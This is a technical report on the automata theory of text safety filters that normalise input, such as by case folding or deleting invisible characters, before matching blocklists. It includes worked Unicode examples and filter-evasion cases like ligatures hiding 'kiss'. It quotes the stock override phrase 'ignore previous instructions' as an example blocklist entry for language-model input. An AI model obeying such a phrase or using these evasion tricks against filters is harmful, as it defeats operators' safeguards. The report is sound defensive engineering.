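# Regular languages and input normalisation in text safety filters

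## How a text filter with a normalisation step works

A text filter is a program that reads text and decides whether to let it through. Websites use filters to block spam and abuse, firewalls use them to block attacks in web requests, and companies that run language models use them to check text before it reaches the model. Many filters look for fixed patterns, which are easy to evade. If a site rejects messages containing "spam", the sender can try "SPAM" or "sPaM". The usual remedy is normalisation, which means rewriting every incoming text into a standard form before checking it for the patterns.

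The normalisation step can be a single operation. Cloudflare, whose firewall screens website traffic, documents a rule that lower-cases the requested host name and then tests whether it equals "www.cloudflare.com". The step can also be a sequence of operations. The source code of the moderation program *A tool for parsing traffic on the jetstream* lower-cases the text, replaces characters that look like plain English letters with those letters, splits accented characters into letter and accent, deletes the accents, and then searches for forbidden words. OpenAI's *Contains PII*, a check for personal data such as phone and credit card numbers, normalises its input so that full-width characters and invisible spaces do not hide a match.

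### Strings and the machines that read them

A string is a finite sequence of symbols, and the alphabet is the finite set that supplies them. Text has two common alphabets. The first consists of code points, the numbers that the Unicode standard assigns to characters. W3C's *Character Model for the World Wide Web* (2026) explains that they run from 0 to 10FFFF in hexadecimal. That makes 1,114,112 possible values; the euro sign, for example, is U+20AC and the German ß is U+00DF. The second alphabet consists of the 256 bytes in which computers store and send text. The common encoding UTF-8 turns each code point into one to four bytes, and ß becomes the pair C3 9F. A filter may work on either alphabet, and both are finite, which is what matters for the theory.

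A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of states that reads a string once, symbol by symbol, and at the end accepts or rejects it. Lagerkvist, in *TDDD14/TDDD85 Lecture 2*, builds one that searches a string of digits for 1234. The same machine with other labels searches a text for the word "spam". It needs five states, one for each amount of progress through the word, and a table that gives the next state for every symbol:

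| State | Progress so far | on s | on p | on a | on m | on anything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| q0 | nothing | q1 | q0 | q0 | q0 | q0 |
| q1 | s | q1 | q2 | q0 | q0 | q0 |
| q2 | sp | q1 | q0 | q3 | q0 | q0 |
| q3 | spa | q1 | q0 | q0 | q4 | q0 |
| q4 | spam found | q4 | q4 | q4 | q4 | q4 |

The machine starts in q0 and accepts if it ends in q4. On the input "spaspam" it passes through q1, q2 and q3, then reads an s instead of an m. It falls back to q1 rather than q0, because that s may begin a new match, and then passes through q2 and q3 to q4. The easiest mistake when building such a machine by hand is to get these fallback entries wrong.

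A finite automaton has five parts: a finite set of states, an alphabet, a transition function that gives exactly one next state for each state and symbol, a start state, and a set of accepting states. A language here means a set of strings, and it is regular if some finite automaton accepts exactly the strings in it. The set of all strings that contain "spam" is regular and infinite. The set of all doubled strings, such as "abab" or "catcat", is not regular. To check that the second half repeats the first, a machine must store the first half, which can be too long for any fixed number of states to record.

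People usually write regular expressions, a compact notation, instead of transition tables. For example, `(a|b)*` stands for any sequence of a's and b's. Classical regular expressions describe exactly the regular languages, and software can translate them into automata.

### The normaliser and the blocked set

A filter with a normalisation step has two parts. The normaliser is a function N that takes any raw string x to its standard form N(x). The blocked set B contains the normalised strings that the filter refuses. The rule is:

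refuse x when N(x) is in B.

Suppose that N lower-cases the text and that B is the set of strings containing "spam". Then N is many-to-one, because it maps all 2⁴ = 16 capitalisations of the word, such as "Spam" and "sPAM", to "spam". A filter without N could list all 16, but each further letter in a word or phrase doubles the length of the list. The phrase "ignore previous instructions" has 26 letters, and so 67,108,864 spellings that differ only in case. If N also deletes invisible characters, no finite list can replace it, because a sender can put any number of these characters between two letters. An automaton can still match every such spelling, because a single transition from a state back to itself covers any number of repetitions.

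Whoever writes B has to use the spelling that the normaliser produces. Wikipedia, for example, lets trusted editors define filters on incoming edits, and its function `ccnorm` converts disguised spellings to a common form. Wikimedia Phabricator's *AbuseFilter*, a ticket in the developers' bug tracker, records that the function used to turn the letters I and L into the digit 1, O into 0 and S into 5. An editor who searched the normalised text for "TESTING" therefore found nothing, even when the edit contained that exact word. The pattern had to be "TE5T1NG". In August 2016 the developers reversed the direction, so that digits became letters. New patterns could then use ordinary letters, but the old ones would have stopped working, so the developers and a number of volunteers had to find and rewrite the affected filters on many wikis around the days of the change. One editor rewrote a filter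 to work under both versions, which left no gap in its coverage.

It is safer to apply N to the search term as well. Wikimedia Phabricator describes a later function, `ccnorm_contains_any`, that does this for any number of terms. The verdict still depends on both N and B, so a change to N can alter it even if B stays the same.

### The pullback and the central question

Take all the raw strings that the filter refuses and put them into one set. This set is the pullback of B under N, also called the preimage:

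N⁻¹(B) = { x : N(x) is in B }.

The pullback contains every raw string that N maps into B. The notation does not imply that N can be undone. For example, case folding, Unicode's mapping for comparing text without regard to case, turns ß into "ss", and the folded text does not show whether an "ss" was originally a ß. If the folded text is in B, the pullback contains both the string with ß and the string with "ss".

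A remark in *CS 373*, Agha and Viswanathan's (2010) lecture slides on the theory of computation, explains the Wikipedia puzzle. Mapping the pullback of a set forward again always gives a subset of the original set, but some members may be missing. Under the old `ccnorm`, "TESTING" was a missing member of B because no raw text normalised to it.

The pullback exists for every N and every B. The question for the rest of the report is whether it is regular, meaning that a finite automaton reading the raw text can give the same verdict as the filter on every input. A regular B does not guarantee this. Suppose N sends every doubled string to "a" and every other string to "b", and B contains only "a". Then B is regular, but its pullback is the set of doubled strings, which no finite automaton recognises. Whether a regular B has a regular pullback therefore depends on N. If N replaces each character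 with a fixed string, the pullback of a regular B is always regular, and the proof is a short construction.

The first reason to want such a raw-text automaton is speed, although the gain is easy to overstate. An automaton does one table lookup per symbol and needs no rewritten copy of the text. If N runs in time proportional to the length of the text, so does normalising first and matching afterwards, and the automaton saves only a pass and some memory. It saves more when compared with engines that match by backtracking, which try one way to fit the pattern and, if that fails, try another. Kumabe and Uezato (2026), in *On the Complexity of the Matching Problem of Regular Expressions with Backreferences*, describe two outages that such engines caused, at Stack Overflow in 2016 and at Cloudflare in 2019. The Stack Overflow expression looked for white space and one invisible character at the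 start or end of a text, which a normaliser would typically trim. On a run of about 20,000 such characters, the engine made about 200 million checks.

Another reason is that the raw text survives. Normalisation removes distinctions, some of which carry meaning. W3C gives the example of 8½, which the more aggressive Unicode normal forms turn into 81/2. The Persian words for "alone" and "bodies" differ in their encoding by one invisible character, the zero-width non-joiner, so a filter that strips invisible characters and passes on the result changes one word into the other. A filter can instead normalise a copy and forward the original, but character positions in the two texts may not match.

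Normalisation can change the length of a text, which matters when the filter has to locate a match. OpenAI's check can mask the spans it detects instead of blocking the whole request, and to do this it needs their positions in the original text. In "Straße spam", the forbidden word occupies characters 8 to 11. After case folding, the text reads "strasse spam" and the word occupies characters 9 to 12. A program that applied these new positions to the original would mask only "pam". It can avoid this by keeping a table of offsets. An automaton that runs on the raw text doesn't need a table to find the end of the match, because it enters its accepting state when it reads the last letter. A second automaton that reads backwards from there can find the beginning.

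For safety work, the best reason to use regular languages is probably that they let engineers prove things about a filter. The complement of a regular language is regular, and so is the intersection of two regular languages. Agha and Viswanathan give the constructions. Swapping accepting and non-accepting states gives the complement. Running two automata side by side, and accepting when both accept, gives the intersection. An engineer can use these to check whether a new version of a filter still refuses everything the old version refused. She builds the automaton for "refused by the old and not by the new" and checks whether any path leads from its start state to an accepting state. If there is no such path, the new filter has no regressions on inputs of any length, which testing on samples cannot establish. If there is one, it gives a raw string that the old filter refused and the new one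 lets through.

### Patterns with backreferences fall outside

Everything so far concerns classical regular expressions. Most practical engines, including the standard libraries of Java, JavaScript and Python, also offer backreferences, which store what one part of the pattern matched and require the same text again later. Even a simple pattern with a backreference can match a language that isn't regular. Kumabe and Uezato give the example of a pattern that captures any string of 0s and 1s and then refers back to it, so that it matches exactly those strings that consist of a binary string written twice.

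Backreferences also break the step from normalised to raw text, because a pattern that uses them on normalised text may have no equivalent of the same kind on raw text. *Deterministic Regular Expressions With Back-References* (Freydenberger and Schmid, 2018) proves this for deterministic patterns, in which the next input symbol always determines the matcher's next step. With the letters renamed, its counterexample is a simple form of case folding. Let B contain every string made of a run of a's, then a b, then an equally long run of a's. A backreference can match these strings because repeating a run of a's also matches its length. Now let N fold A to a. The raw filter has to accept any mixture of a and A, then a b, then any mixture of the same length. A backreference can't do this because it can only match the exact letters of the first mixture again.

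Patterns of this class also limit what can be proved about a filter. Freydenberger and Schmid showed that no algorithm can decide, for every two such patterns, whether some string matches both. The regression check above depends on answering that kind of question.

The guarantees in this report therefore cover only patterns without backreferences. A filter written for an engine that offers backreferences is still covered if its patterns do not use them. Some patterns that use backreferences can be rewritten without them. For example, a pattern for any doubled letter can be written as a list of alternatives, "aa" or "bb" and so on. Lookaround, another common extension, tests the text before or after a position without consuming it. The guarantees still hold for patterns with lookaround because, as Kumabe and Uezato note, classical expressions with lookaround still describe only regular languages.

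### Exactness and adequacy

Two different claims can hide behind the statement that a raw-text filter "works".

Exactness is the claim that the raw filter and the normalised filter agree on every string. If R is the set of raw strings that the automaton accepts as forbidden, exactness means R = N⁻¹(B). A single missing or extra string in R makes the claim false. The claim involves only N, B and the automaton, which are all fully specified, so it can be proved or disproved mathematically.

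The downstream reader is whatever acts on the text after the filter, which may be a program, a person or a language model. Let H be the set of raw strings that this reader would take to carry the forbidden content. The normalised filter is adequate if it catches every string in H, which means that H lies inside N⁻¹(B). One can sometimes write H down for a program with a published specification, but nobody can do so for a person or a language model, so adequacy then has to be tested by experiment.

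Whether a filter is adequate can depend on which program reads the text, as an example from W3C shows. An XML document contains the word "suçon" written as `su&#xE7;on`, with an escape code for the ç. A search for "suçon" fails in a plain text editor, which treats the escape code as six ordinary characters, but succeeds in an XML browser, which expands the code first. A filter that lower-cases its input and blocks "suçon" lets the document through, and an exact raw-text automaton correctly does the same. The filter is adequate if the document is opened in the text editor, but not if it is opened in the browser, which displays the forbidden word.

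An exact translation thus preserves every gap and every false alarm in the original filter. After the 2016 change, a Wikipedia developer pointed out that normalising both the text and the search term "1488" would catch disguised forms of the number but would also match "IA88", because the normaliser now mapped 1 to I and 4 to A. No improvement to the automaton can remove that match, since it follows from N. Someone has to decide whether readers would see a number in "IA88".

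## Character-by-character mappings: the exact construction

Some normalisation steps replace each character with a fixed string, regardless of the characters around it. Lowercasing English text and deleting zero-width spaces both work this way. For any such step, a mechanical procedure converts the automaton for the blocked set into one that reads raw text and gives the same results, without adding states.

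### String homomorphisms

Mathematicians call such a replacement a string homomorphism. It starts from a table that gives a string h(a) for each raw character a. To apply h to a whole text, one looks up each character and joins the results:

h(a₁a₂…aₙ) = h(a₁)h(a₂)…h(aₙ).

The empty string, written ε, maps to itself. The string h(a) may have one character, several, or none. In an example from Agha and Viswanathan, h(0) = ab and h(1) = ba, so h(0011) = ababbaba.

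Agha and Viswanathan also point out that the homomorphisms are exactly the functions that respect concatenation, meaning that h(xy) = h(x)h(y) for all strings x and y. A quick test for a normaliser is therefore to cut a text anywhere, normalise the two pieces separately, and see whether joining them gives the same result as normalising the whole. Deleting every space passes this test, but replacing each run of spaces with a single space fails it, because a cut in the middle of a run leaves one space on each side.

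Unicode's full case folding is a character-by-character mapping by definition. Rule R4 in *Conformance*, the chapter of the Unicode Standard that sets out what compliant software must do, maps each character C in a string to Case_Folding(C). These values come from the data file CaseFolding.txt, where each line has a status letter. Rule R4 uses the lines marked C (common), which replace one character with one other, and those marked F (full), which replace one character with several, as when ß becomes "ss".

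Lower-casing differs slightly from case folding, because the small form of the Greek capital sigma depends on whether the letter ends a word. Case folding has no such context rules. It also doesn't always produce small letters. Unicode 8.0 added small Cherokee letters, but the Unicode Consortium had already promised not to change the foldings of the capitals, so Cherokee text folds to capitals. A blocklist pattern written in small Cherokee letters can therefore never match case-folded text.

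### The theorem and its proof

If B is a regular language and h is a string homomorphism, then the pullback h⁻¹(B) is regular. If an automaton with n states recognises B, then an automaton with n states also recognises h⁻¹(B).

The construction skips the intermediate text. When the original filter reads a ß, it writes "ss", and its automaton then takes two steps, one for each s. The new automaton reads the ß itself and goes straight from the state before those two steps to the state after them.

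For the proof, let M be an automaton for B, with transition function δ and start state q₀. Write δ*(q, w) for the state that M reaches if it starts in q and reads the whole string w. Then δ*(q, ε) = q, and reading a string in two parts leads to the same state as reading it in one go:

δ*(q, uv) = δ*(δ*(q, u), v).

The new automaton M′ has the same states, the same start state and the same accepting states as M. It reads raw characters, and its transition function is

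δ′(q, a) = δ*(q, h(a)).

It remains to show that the two machines stay in step, meaning that after any raw string x, M′ is in the state that M reaches on h(x). The argument goes by induction on the length of x. If x is empty, then h(x) is empty too, and both machines are in q₀. Now suppose that the claim holds for a string y, and let x be y followed by one more character a. After reading y, M′ is in the state p = δ*(q₀, h(y)). Reading a takes it to

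δ′(p, a) = δ*(p, h(a)) = δ*(q₀, h(y)h(a)) = δ*(q₀, h(ya)).

The first equality follows from the definition of δ′, the second joins the two parts of the reading, and the third follows from the definition of a homomorphism. So the claim holds for x as well. Since M and M′ have the same accepting states, M′ accepts x exactly when M accepts h(x), that is, when h(x) is in B.

Langlib, a library of results about formal languages for the proof checker Lean, includes a computer-checked version of this proof. Its page *Regular Closure Under Inverse Homomorphism* builds the new machine in the same way, keeping the old states and processing all of h(a) in one transition. The Lean statement does not require the raw alphabet to be finite. However, it covers only the theorem, not any particular filter. Langlib marks the construction as "noncomputable", so Lean does not compile it into a program, and an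 engineer who writes her own table builder still has to test or verify it.

### An example: blocking "kiss"

Suppose a filter applies full case folding and blocks every text that then contains "kiss". On folded text this takes five states, just as "spam" did. To convert the automaton, one has to know which raw characters fold to k, i or s, or to a longer string that could take part in a match. These are the mappings that matter, apart from the small letters, which stay as they are:

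| Raw character | Code point | Full case folding |
|---|---|---|
| K | U+004B | k |
| Kelvin sign (looks like K) | U+212A | k |
| I | U+0049 | i |
| S | U+0053 | s |
| ſ (long s) | U+017F | s |
| ß | U+00DF | ss |
| ẞ (capital ß) | U+1E9E | ss |
| ligature of long s and t | U+FB05 | st |
| ligature of s and t | U+FB06 | st |

The LLVM compiler project's source file *UnicodeCaseFold.cpp*, which a script in the project generates from CaseFolding.txt, contains the rows in which one letter replaces another. Scherer's *Add Simple_Case_Folding mappings for three existing characters* (2023) lists the folding of both ligatures. The documentation of OpenJDK, the open-source version of Java, gives the folding of ß.

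Applying δ′ to each state and character produces the automaton for raw text:

| State | Progress so far | on k, K, Kelvin sign | on i, I | on s, S, long s | on ß, ẞ | on either st ligature | on anything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| q0 | nothing | q1 | q0 | q0 | q0 | q0 | q0 |
| q1 | k | q1 | q2 | q0 | q0 | q0 | q0 |
| q2 | ki | q1 | q0 | q3 | q4 | q0 | q0 |
| q3 | kis | q1 | q0 | q4 | q4 | q4 | q0 |
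| q4 | kiss found | q4 | q4 | q4 | q4 | q4 | q4 |

In the ß column, for example, the new automaton goes directly from q2 to q4 because the old one, reading ss, moves from q2 to q3 and then to q4. On the st ligature, the new automaton goes from q2 to q0, because the s takes the old one to q3 but the t then breaks the match and returns it to q0. The last column also includes some characters that expand, such as the fi ligature. From q1, the f sends the old automaton back to q0, and the i leaves it there.

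Sixty-six raw strings fold to exactly "kiss". There are three ways to write the k and two ways to write the i. The Turkish dotted capital İ is not a third, because it folds to an i followed by a combining dot. The double s can be two characters, each of them s, S or long s, which gives nine possibilities, or a single ß or ẞ, which brings the total to 11. Multiplying these gives 3 × 2 × 11 = 66.

The count of 66 is correct for Unicode 17.0. Version 18.0, released in September 2026, adds a letter that early mathematicians used for the fifth power of an unknown. The Unicode Consortium's chart *Latin Extended-G* (2026) describes it as a ligature of long s and s and gives ß as its equivalent. If it folds to "ss", as ß does, there are 12 ways to write the double s and 72 spellings of the word. An automaton with the older table would treat the new letter as "anything else" and let the six extra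 spellings through.

### Characters that are only partly inside the match

A pattern written by hand to replace the filter, with three alternatives for the k, two for the i and 11 for the double s, matches all 66 spellings but misses some texts that the original filter blocks.

The letters "kis" followed by the st ligature fold to "kisst", which contains "kiss", so the original filter refuses the text. But none of the 66 spellings occurs in the raw text, because the second s shares a character with the t. Someone who writes "kissthem" without a space can therefore use the ligature to hide the word from the pattern. The pattern also misses "kisß", which folds to "kisss", because the match ends halfway through the ß.

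The five-state table catches both, since q3 leads to q4 on ß and on the ligatures. It also shows that, after "ki", a correct pattern must accept either ß or ẞ, or one of the three single forms of s followed by any of the seven characters whose folding begins with s. That makes 3 × 2 × (2 + 3 × 7) = 138 raw strings, and a text is in the pullback exactly when it contains at least one of them. The handwritten pattern misses 72 of the 138.

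These cases create a small problem for filters that mask a match instead of refusing the whole text. When "kis" is followed by the ligature, no span of the raw text corresponds exactly to "kiss", so the program has to mask the whole ligature, including the t.

The old automaton can also pass through an accepting state in the middle of a raw character. Suppose that B contains the texts that end in "kis". When the old automaton reads "kiss", the folded form of "kiß", it enters an accepting state after the first s and leaves it after the second. The new automaton makes both moves in one step when it reads ß, and ends in a non-accepting state. This is correct because the folded text ends in "kiss", not "kis".

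Expanding characters complicate matching software. Perl's developers write in their source repository that ß, the only character with a code point below 256 that folds to more than one character, "creates lots of special cases". The construction handles expanding characters without special cases because the same formula fills every column.

### Simple and full folding

CaseFolding.txt also supports simple case folding, which maps each code point to exactly one code point. It uses the C lines and the lines marked S (simple). It maps ẞ to ß and leaves ß unchanged.

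Simple folding is also a homomorphism, so the theorem applies to it, but the pullback is smaller. The number of raw strings that fold to "kiss" drops from 66 to 3 × 2 × 3 × 3 = 54, because the 12 spellings with ß or ẞ no longer fold to it. "kis" followed by the st ligature also gets past the filter. With simple folding, a handwritten pattern that lists the alternatives for each letter is exact, because each raw character folds to one character and so can't lie partly inside a match.

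Which variant a filter uses often depends on the software it is built on. Scherer gives JavaScript's regular expressions as an example of simple folding. Java 26 adds a comparison that uses full folding and, according to OpenJDK, treats "Fuß" and "FUSS" as equal. Moving a check from one to the other can change how the filter classifies "kiß", even if the blocklist stays the same.

Scherer also describes a problem with deriving simple folding from full folding. A convenient way to find the characters that match under simple folding is to group all characters by their full folding and keep only the one-to-one character mappings. This worked except for six characters, which form three pairs. One pair is the two st ligatures. Both have the full folding "st", so the method grouped them together, but they should not have matched because simple folding left each unchanged. In 2022 it turned out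 that Chrome's implementation needed exceptions for these six characters. Scherer proposed adding three simple mappings so that each pair would match under both variants, and LLVM's file now has all three.

### Characters that map to nothing

A homomorphism can delete a character by mapping it to the empty string. Filters use this for invisible characters such as the zero-width space and the soft hyphen, which marks where a word may break at the end of a line. The IETF's *draft hoffman stringprep 03*, an early proposal from the body that sets Internet standards, already had a section on characters "commonly mapped to nothing" next to its section on case folding.

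If h(a) = ε, the construction gives

δ′(q, a) = δ*(q, ε) = q.

Each state thus gets a transition on a back to itself, called a self-loop. In the "kiss" table, all deleted characters share one new column, which reads q0, q1, q2, q3, q4 from top to bottom. Infinitely many raw strings now normalise to "kiss", and the automaton recognises all of them with the same five states.

Deletion can widen a filter in ways its author didn't have in mind. Suppose a website blocks empty user names, so that B contains ε. The pullback then contains every name that consists only of invisible characters. The raw automaton blocks them all, because its start state is accepting and the self-loops keep it there. This result is probably welcome.

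Deletion is a homomorphism only when it removes single characters. If a program deletes a longer string, such as an HTML tag, whether a character survives depends on its neighbours. Rule R5 in *Conformance*, Unicode's combined operation for comparing identifiers, first folds each character, merges variants and drops a class of ignorable characters, all one character at a time. It then applies the normalisation form NFC, which can merge a letter with an accent that follows it. The Unicode Consortium warns that the property that defines the ignorable characters may change between versions, so anyone who builds an automaton from it should record the version.

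### Combining rules and steps

Filters in real use have many rules, exceptions to those rules, and several normalisation steps. Pullbacks are convenient for all of this. For any function N and any two sets A and B of normalised strings,

N⁻¹(A ∪ B) = N⁻¹(A) ∪ N⁻¹(B),

N⁻¹(A ∩ B) = N⁻¹(A) ∩ N⁻¹(B),

and the pullback of the complement of B is the complement of N⁻¹(B). All three follow from the fact that N turns each raw string x into exactly one string N(x). That string is in A ∩ B when it is in A and in B, and it is in the complement of B when it is not in B.

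A team can therefore convert each rule separately and combine the results later. If the filter should block "kiss" unless the text contains "kissing gate", the engineers can build a raw automaton for each phrase and then form their product. Forming the product on normalised text and converting it afterwards gives the same machine, with the same pairs of states and transitions.

The laws also make the regression check from the previous section more precise. Suppose an old blocklist contains both "kiss" and "KISS", and someone deletes the entry in capitals. The old and new blocklists differ as sets of normalised strings, because only the old one contains "KISS". But no raw text folds to "KISS", so the two pullbacks are equal, and a check on the raw automata correctly finds no change.

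When a text goes through one normaliser N₁ and then another, N₂, the pullback works backwards:

(N₂ ∘ N₁)⁻¹(B) = N₁⁻¹(N₂⁻¹(B)).

The engineer first converts the automaton for the last step, because the blocked set describes that step's output, and then converts the result for the step before. The order of the steps affects what the filter catches. Suppose one step folds case and another replaces each dollar sign with a capital S. If folding comes first, "ki$$" becomes "kiSS" and the filter misses it, but if the replacement comes first, it becomes "kiss". When both steps are homomorphisms, their composition is also a homomorphism, which maps each character a to h₂(h₁(a)), so a chain of any number of homomorphisms needs only one conversion.

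Encoding can be one of the steps, since UTF-8 always turns a given code point into the same bytes and is therefore a homomorphism from code points to bytes. An engineer can therefore convert an automaton that reads bytes into one that reads code points without adding states. Joining up the text of a language model's tokens is also a homomorphism. Decoding bytes into code points is not a homomorphism, because the same byte can belong to different characters. For example, 9F is the second byte of ß when it follows C3, but part of another character when it follows other bytes.

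### Why the forward direction is harder

The forward image h(R) of a set R of raw strings is the set of normalised strings that members of R produce. If R is regular, so is h(R). Agha and Viswanathan prove this by taking a regular expression for R and replacing each character a with the string h(a).

The automaton is harder to build than the one for a pullback because an s in the folded text could come from an s, an S, a long s or the first half of a ß in the raw text. For mappings from letter to letter, Langlib's *Regular Closure Under Homomorphism* uses a nondeterministic automaton, which may have several possible next states and accepts if at least one sequence of choices ends in an accepting state. Here, each choice is a raw letter that could have produced the letter being read. Engineers can convert such an automaton into a deterministic one, but n states may become as many as 2ⁿ.

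Forward images preserve unions, but not intersections or complements. Let R contain only "kiß" and S contain only "kiss". The two sets have no member in common, so the image of their intersection is empty. But folding maps both strings to "kiss", so the intersection of their images contains "kiss". Complements fail on the same pair. The string "kiss" is in the complement of R and folds to itself, so it is in the image of that complement. But it is also in the image of R, so it is not in the complement of R's image.

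Exceptions written for raw text therefore do not carry over to folded text. If an old filter blocks "kiss" and explicitly allows "kiß", folding both rules gives one rule that blocks "kiss" and another that allows it.

### The size of the table

The construction keeps the number of states the same, but the transition table may need many more columns. With one column for each of the 1,114,112 code points, the five-state automaton for "kiss" needs 5,570,560 entries. A blocklist that takes 10,000 states would need more than 11 billion.

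Almost all of these columns are identical. Two characters need separate columns only if they lead to different states from at least one state. In the "kiss" automaton for Unicode 17.0, 12 code points fill the first five groups in the table above, and the other 1,114,100 share the last. If the program stores one column per group, the transition table has 30 entries, or 35 with the column for deleted characters. The program then needs a second lookup per character to find its group.

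The number of groups depends mainly on the patterns. However many characters Unicode contains, a blocklist that uses only the 26 lowercase English letters needs at most one group for each letter, one for each different expansion, one for deleted characters and one for everything else. The Unicode Consortium's *BETA Unicode® 18.0.0* announced 13,047 new characters, of which 11,328 belong to Seal, an old form of Chinese writing without upper and lower case. For an English blocklist, all the Seal characters go into the group for everything else.

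Finding a character's group also takes little memory, because characters with similar foldings are often next to each other in Unicode. LLVM's code for simple folding handles A to Z by adding 32 to the code point, and 80 small Cherokee letters with a single subtraction.

### What the filter can no longer distinguish

If two raw strings x and y have the same normal form, then N(x) is in B exactly when N(y) is. The pullback of any B therefore contains both x and y or neither.

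In German, "Maße" means dimensions and "Masse" means mass. Full case folding turns both into "masse", so a filter that works on folded text cannot block one and allow the other. Simple folding keeps the two words distinct, but it also lets "kiß" through when the blocklist contains "kiss". Choosing a normaliser therefore means choosing which of these errors to accept for every pattern on the blocklist.

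The converse also holds for homomorphisms. Suppose a regular set R of raw strings contains either all or none of the strings with any given normal form. Then R equals h⁻¹(h(R)), and since the forward image h(R) is regular, R is the pullback of a regular blocked set. A regular raw filter can thus be rewritten as "normalise, then match" exactly when it treats all strings with the same normal form alike.

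This helps when moving an old filter to normalised text. If R separates such strings, h⁻¹(h(R)) is the smallest filter on normalised text that still blocks everything R blocks, and subtracting R from it gives the newly blocked texts. For example, if R blocks any text containing "kiss" in lower case, h⁻¹(h(R)) is the five-state automaton from the table, and the newly blocked texts include "KISS", "kiß" and "kis" with the ligature.

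A team can restore a distinction that the normaliser removes by adding a rule on raw text. Suppose a site that blocks "kiss" has a member whose surname is Kiß. Exempting every text that contains "Kiß" would let a sender get any message through by adding the name. A narrower rule takes that one spelling off the list of 138 and keeps the other 137. This lets the member use his name, though it also lets anyone else write "Kiß me". The result is still a regular language, so a single automaton can check it, but no filter on folded text is equivalent to it.

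## Mappings that depend on context, and checking sanitisers automatically

Lower-casing would fit the construction for character-by-character mappings if not for the Greek capital sigma, Σ, which becomes ς at the end of a word and σ everywhere else. "ΦΩΣ" (light) becomes "φως", while "ΦΩΣΦΟΡΟΣ" (phosphorus) becomes "φωσφορος", which contains both forms. The pullback therefore needs a more general machine.

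### When a sigma counts as final

The Unicode Consortium decides between the two forms with a condition named Final_Sigma, which uses two classes of characters. Cased characters are, roughly, the letters of scripts that have capitals and small letters. Case-ignorable characters include accents, apostrophes, full stops and invisible formatting characters. A Σ becomes ς if it meets both of these requirements, and σ otherwise:

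- Going back from the Σ and skipping any case-ignorable characters, one arrives at a cased character.
- Going forward from the Σ and skipping any case-ignorable characters, one does not arrive at a cased character.

A few characters belong to both classes, such as the small iota written under a vowel in Greek (U+0345). These are skipped rather than counted as letters, so a Σ preceded only by this mark becomes σ.

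Lower-casing fails the cut test from the previous section. Cutting "ΦΩΣ" before its last letter and lower-casing the pieces gives "φω" and "σ", because a Σ on its own has no letter before it. Joined, they make "φωσ", whereas lower-casing the whole word gives "φως". Lower-casing is therefore not a string homomorphism, but case folding is, because it maps Σ, σ and ς all to σ.

This affects what a blocklist catches. Suppose a filter lower-cases its input and then blocks any text containing "φως", the dictionary spelling. It catches "ΦΩΣ" as a separate word but misses "ΦΩΣ.GR", which becomes "φωσ.gr" because the full stop is case-ignorable and the G is a cased letter. The filter also misses "φωσ", typed with the wrong small sigma, and "ϕως", typed with the mathematical phi symbol (U+03D5), because lower-casing leaves small letters unchanged.

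A filter that folds both the text and the blocklist entry, to "φωσ", catches all these spellings. They all have the capitals ΦΩΣ, and the Unicode Consortium specifies folding so that two strings which are case variants under any of its full case conversions fold to the same string. However, the folding filter also wrongly blocks "ΦΩΣΦΟΡΟΣ", which the lower-casing filter allows.

### Transducers and the product construction

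A finite-state transducer is a finite automaton that also writes output. Each transition reads one character and writes a string, which may be empty. A state may have several transitions for the same character, so one text can have several runs, but a run counts only if it ends in an accepting state. A transducer is single-valued if no text has more than one output. A transducer used as a normaliser must give every text exactly one output.

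Replacing each run of spaces with a single space is not a homomorphism either. It takes a transducer with two states, which record whether the last character was a space. If it was, the transducer writes nothing when it reads another space. In all other cases, it copies the character it reads. A homomorphism needs only one state, because its output for each character doesn't depend on the characters before it.

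Now let T be a transducer for the normaliser N, with m states, and let M be an automaton for the blocked set B, with n states and transition function δ. The raw automaton has pairs (p, q) as its states, where p is a state of T and q a state of M. Whenever T can go from p to p′ by reading a and writing v, the raw automaton gets the transition

(p, q) → (p′, δ*(q, v)) on a.

The filter's state q therefore advances on whatever string v the transducer writes, and stays the same if v is empty. The raw automaton starts in the pair of start states and accepts in pairs where both states are accepting.

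Induction on the length of x, much as for homomorphisms, shows that after reading x the raw automaton can be in (p, q) exactly when T has a run on x that ends in p and writes a string that takes M from its start state to q. The raw automaton therefore accepts x exactly when N(x) is in B. So the pullback of a regular set under a finite-state transducer is regular, and an automaton with at most m × n states recognises it. For a homomorphism, m is 1, which gives the n states of the previous section.

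Veanes, Hooimeijer and colleagues, in *Symbolic Finite State Transducers* (2012), call the pullback the inverse image and compute it by composing the two machines. Their algorithm searches outward from the pair of start states, so it builds only pairs that some text can reach. It then deletes the pairs that cannot lead to an accepting pair.

### Working through the sigma

A transducer for lower-casing needs four states. This table gives the next state for each kind of character. Characters that are both cased and case-ignorable count as case-ignorable. Outside the Σ column, the machine outputs the character's ordinary lowercase form.

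| State | What it records | on Σ | on another cased character | on a case-ignorable character | on anything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p0 | no letter before | write σ, p1 | p1 | p0 | p0 |
| p1 | letter before | write ς, p2; or write σ, p3 | p1 | p1 | p0 |
| p2 | ς written, no letter may follow | none | none | p2 | p0 |
| p3 | σ written, a letter must follow | write ς, p2; or write σ, p3 | p1 | p3 | none |

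When the machine reads a Σ after a letter, the correct lowercase form depends on what follows. The machine has a transition for each form, and states p2 and p3 record what must follow for that form to be correct. On "ΦΩΣ.GR", one run writes ς and goes to p2, and another writes σ and goes to p3. Both stay in the same state on the full stop. On the G, the run in p2 fails because it has no transition, while the run in p3 continues to p1. If the text ends after "ΦΩΣ" instead, the run in p3 fails, because p3 is the only non-accepting state. Only one of the two forms is correct in any text, so exactly one run succeeds.

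The filter for "φως" has four states, giving 16 possible pairs, of which 10 are reachable. The pairs form a nondeterministic automaton because of the guesses. The usual conversion to a deterministic automaton follows all runs at once, so each new state is a set of pairs, and there can be up to 2ᵐⁿ states.

The bound is much smaller if the transducer is single-valued. If every state of T can still lead to an accepting state, two runs that reach the same state of T on the same text must have written the same string. Otherwise, some continuation to an accepting state would give one text two different outputs. Each set therefore contains at most one filter state for each transducer state, so there are at most (n + 1)ᵐ sets. For the sigma, this lowers the limit from 65,536 to 625.

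The actual number is five, one more than the filter on lower-cased text:

| State | Progress so far | on φ, Φ | on ω, Ω, ohm sign | on ς | on Σ | on another cased character | on a case-ignorable character | on anything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r0 | nothing | r1 | r0 | r0 | r0 | r0 | r0 | r0 |
| r1 | φ | r1 | r2 | r0 | r0 | r0 | r0 | r0 |
| r2 | φω | r1 | r0 | r4 | r3 | r0 | r0 | r0 |
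| r3 | φω and a Σ of unknown form | r1 | r0 | r0 | r0 | r0 | r3 | r4 |
| r4 | φως found | r4 | r4 | r4 | r4 | r4 | r4 | r4 |

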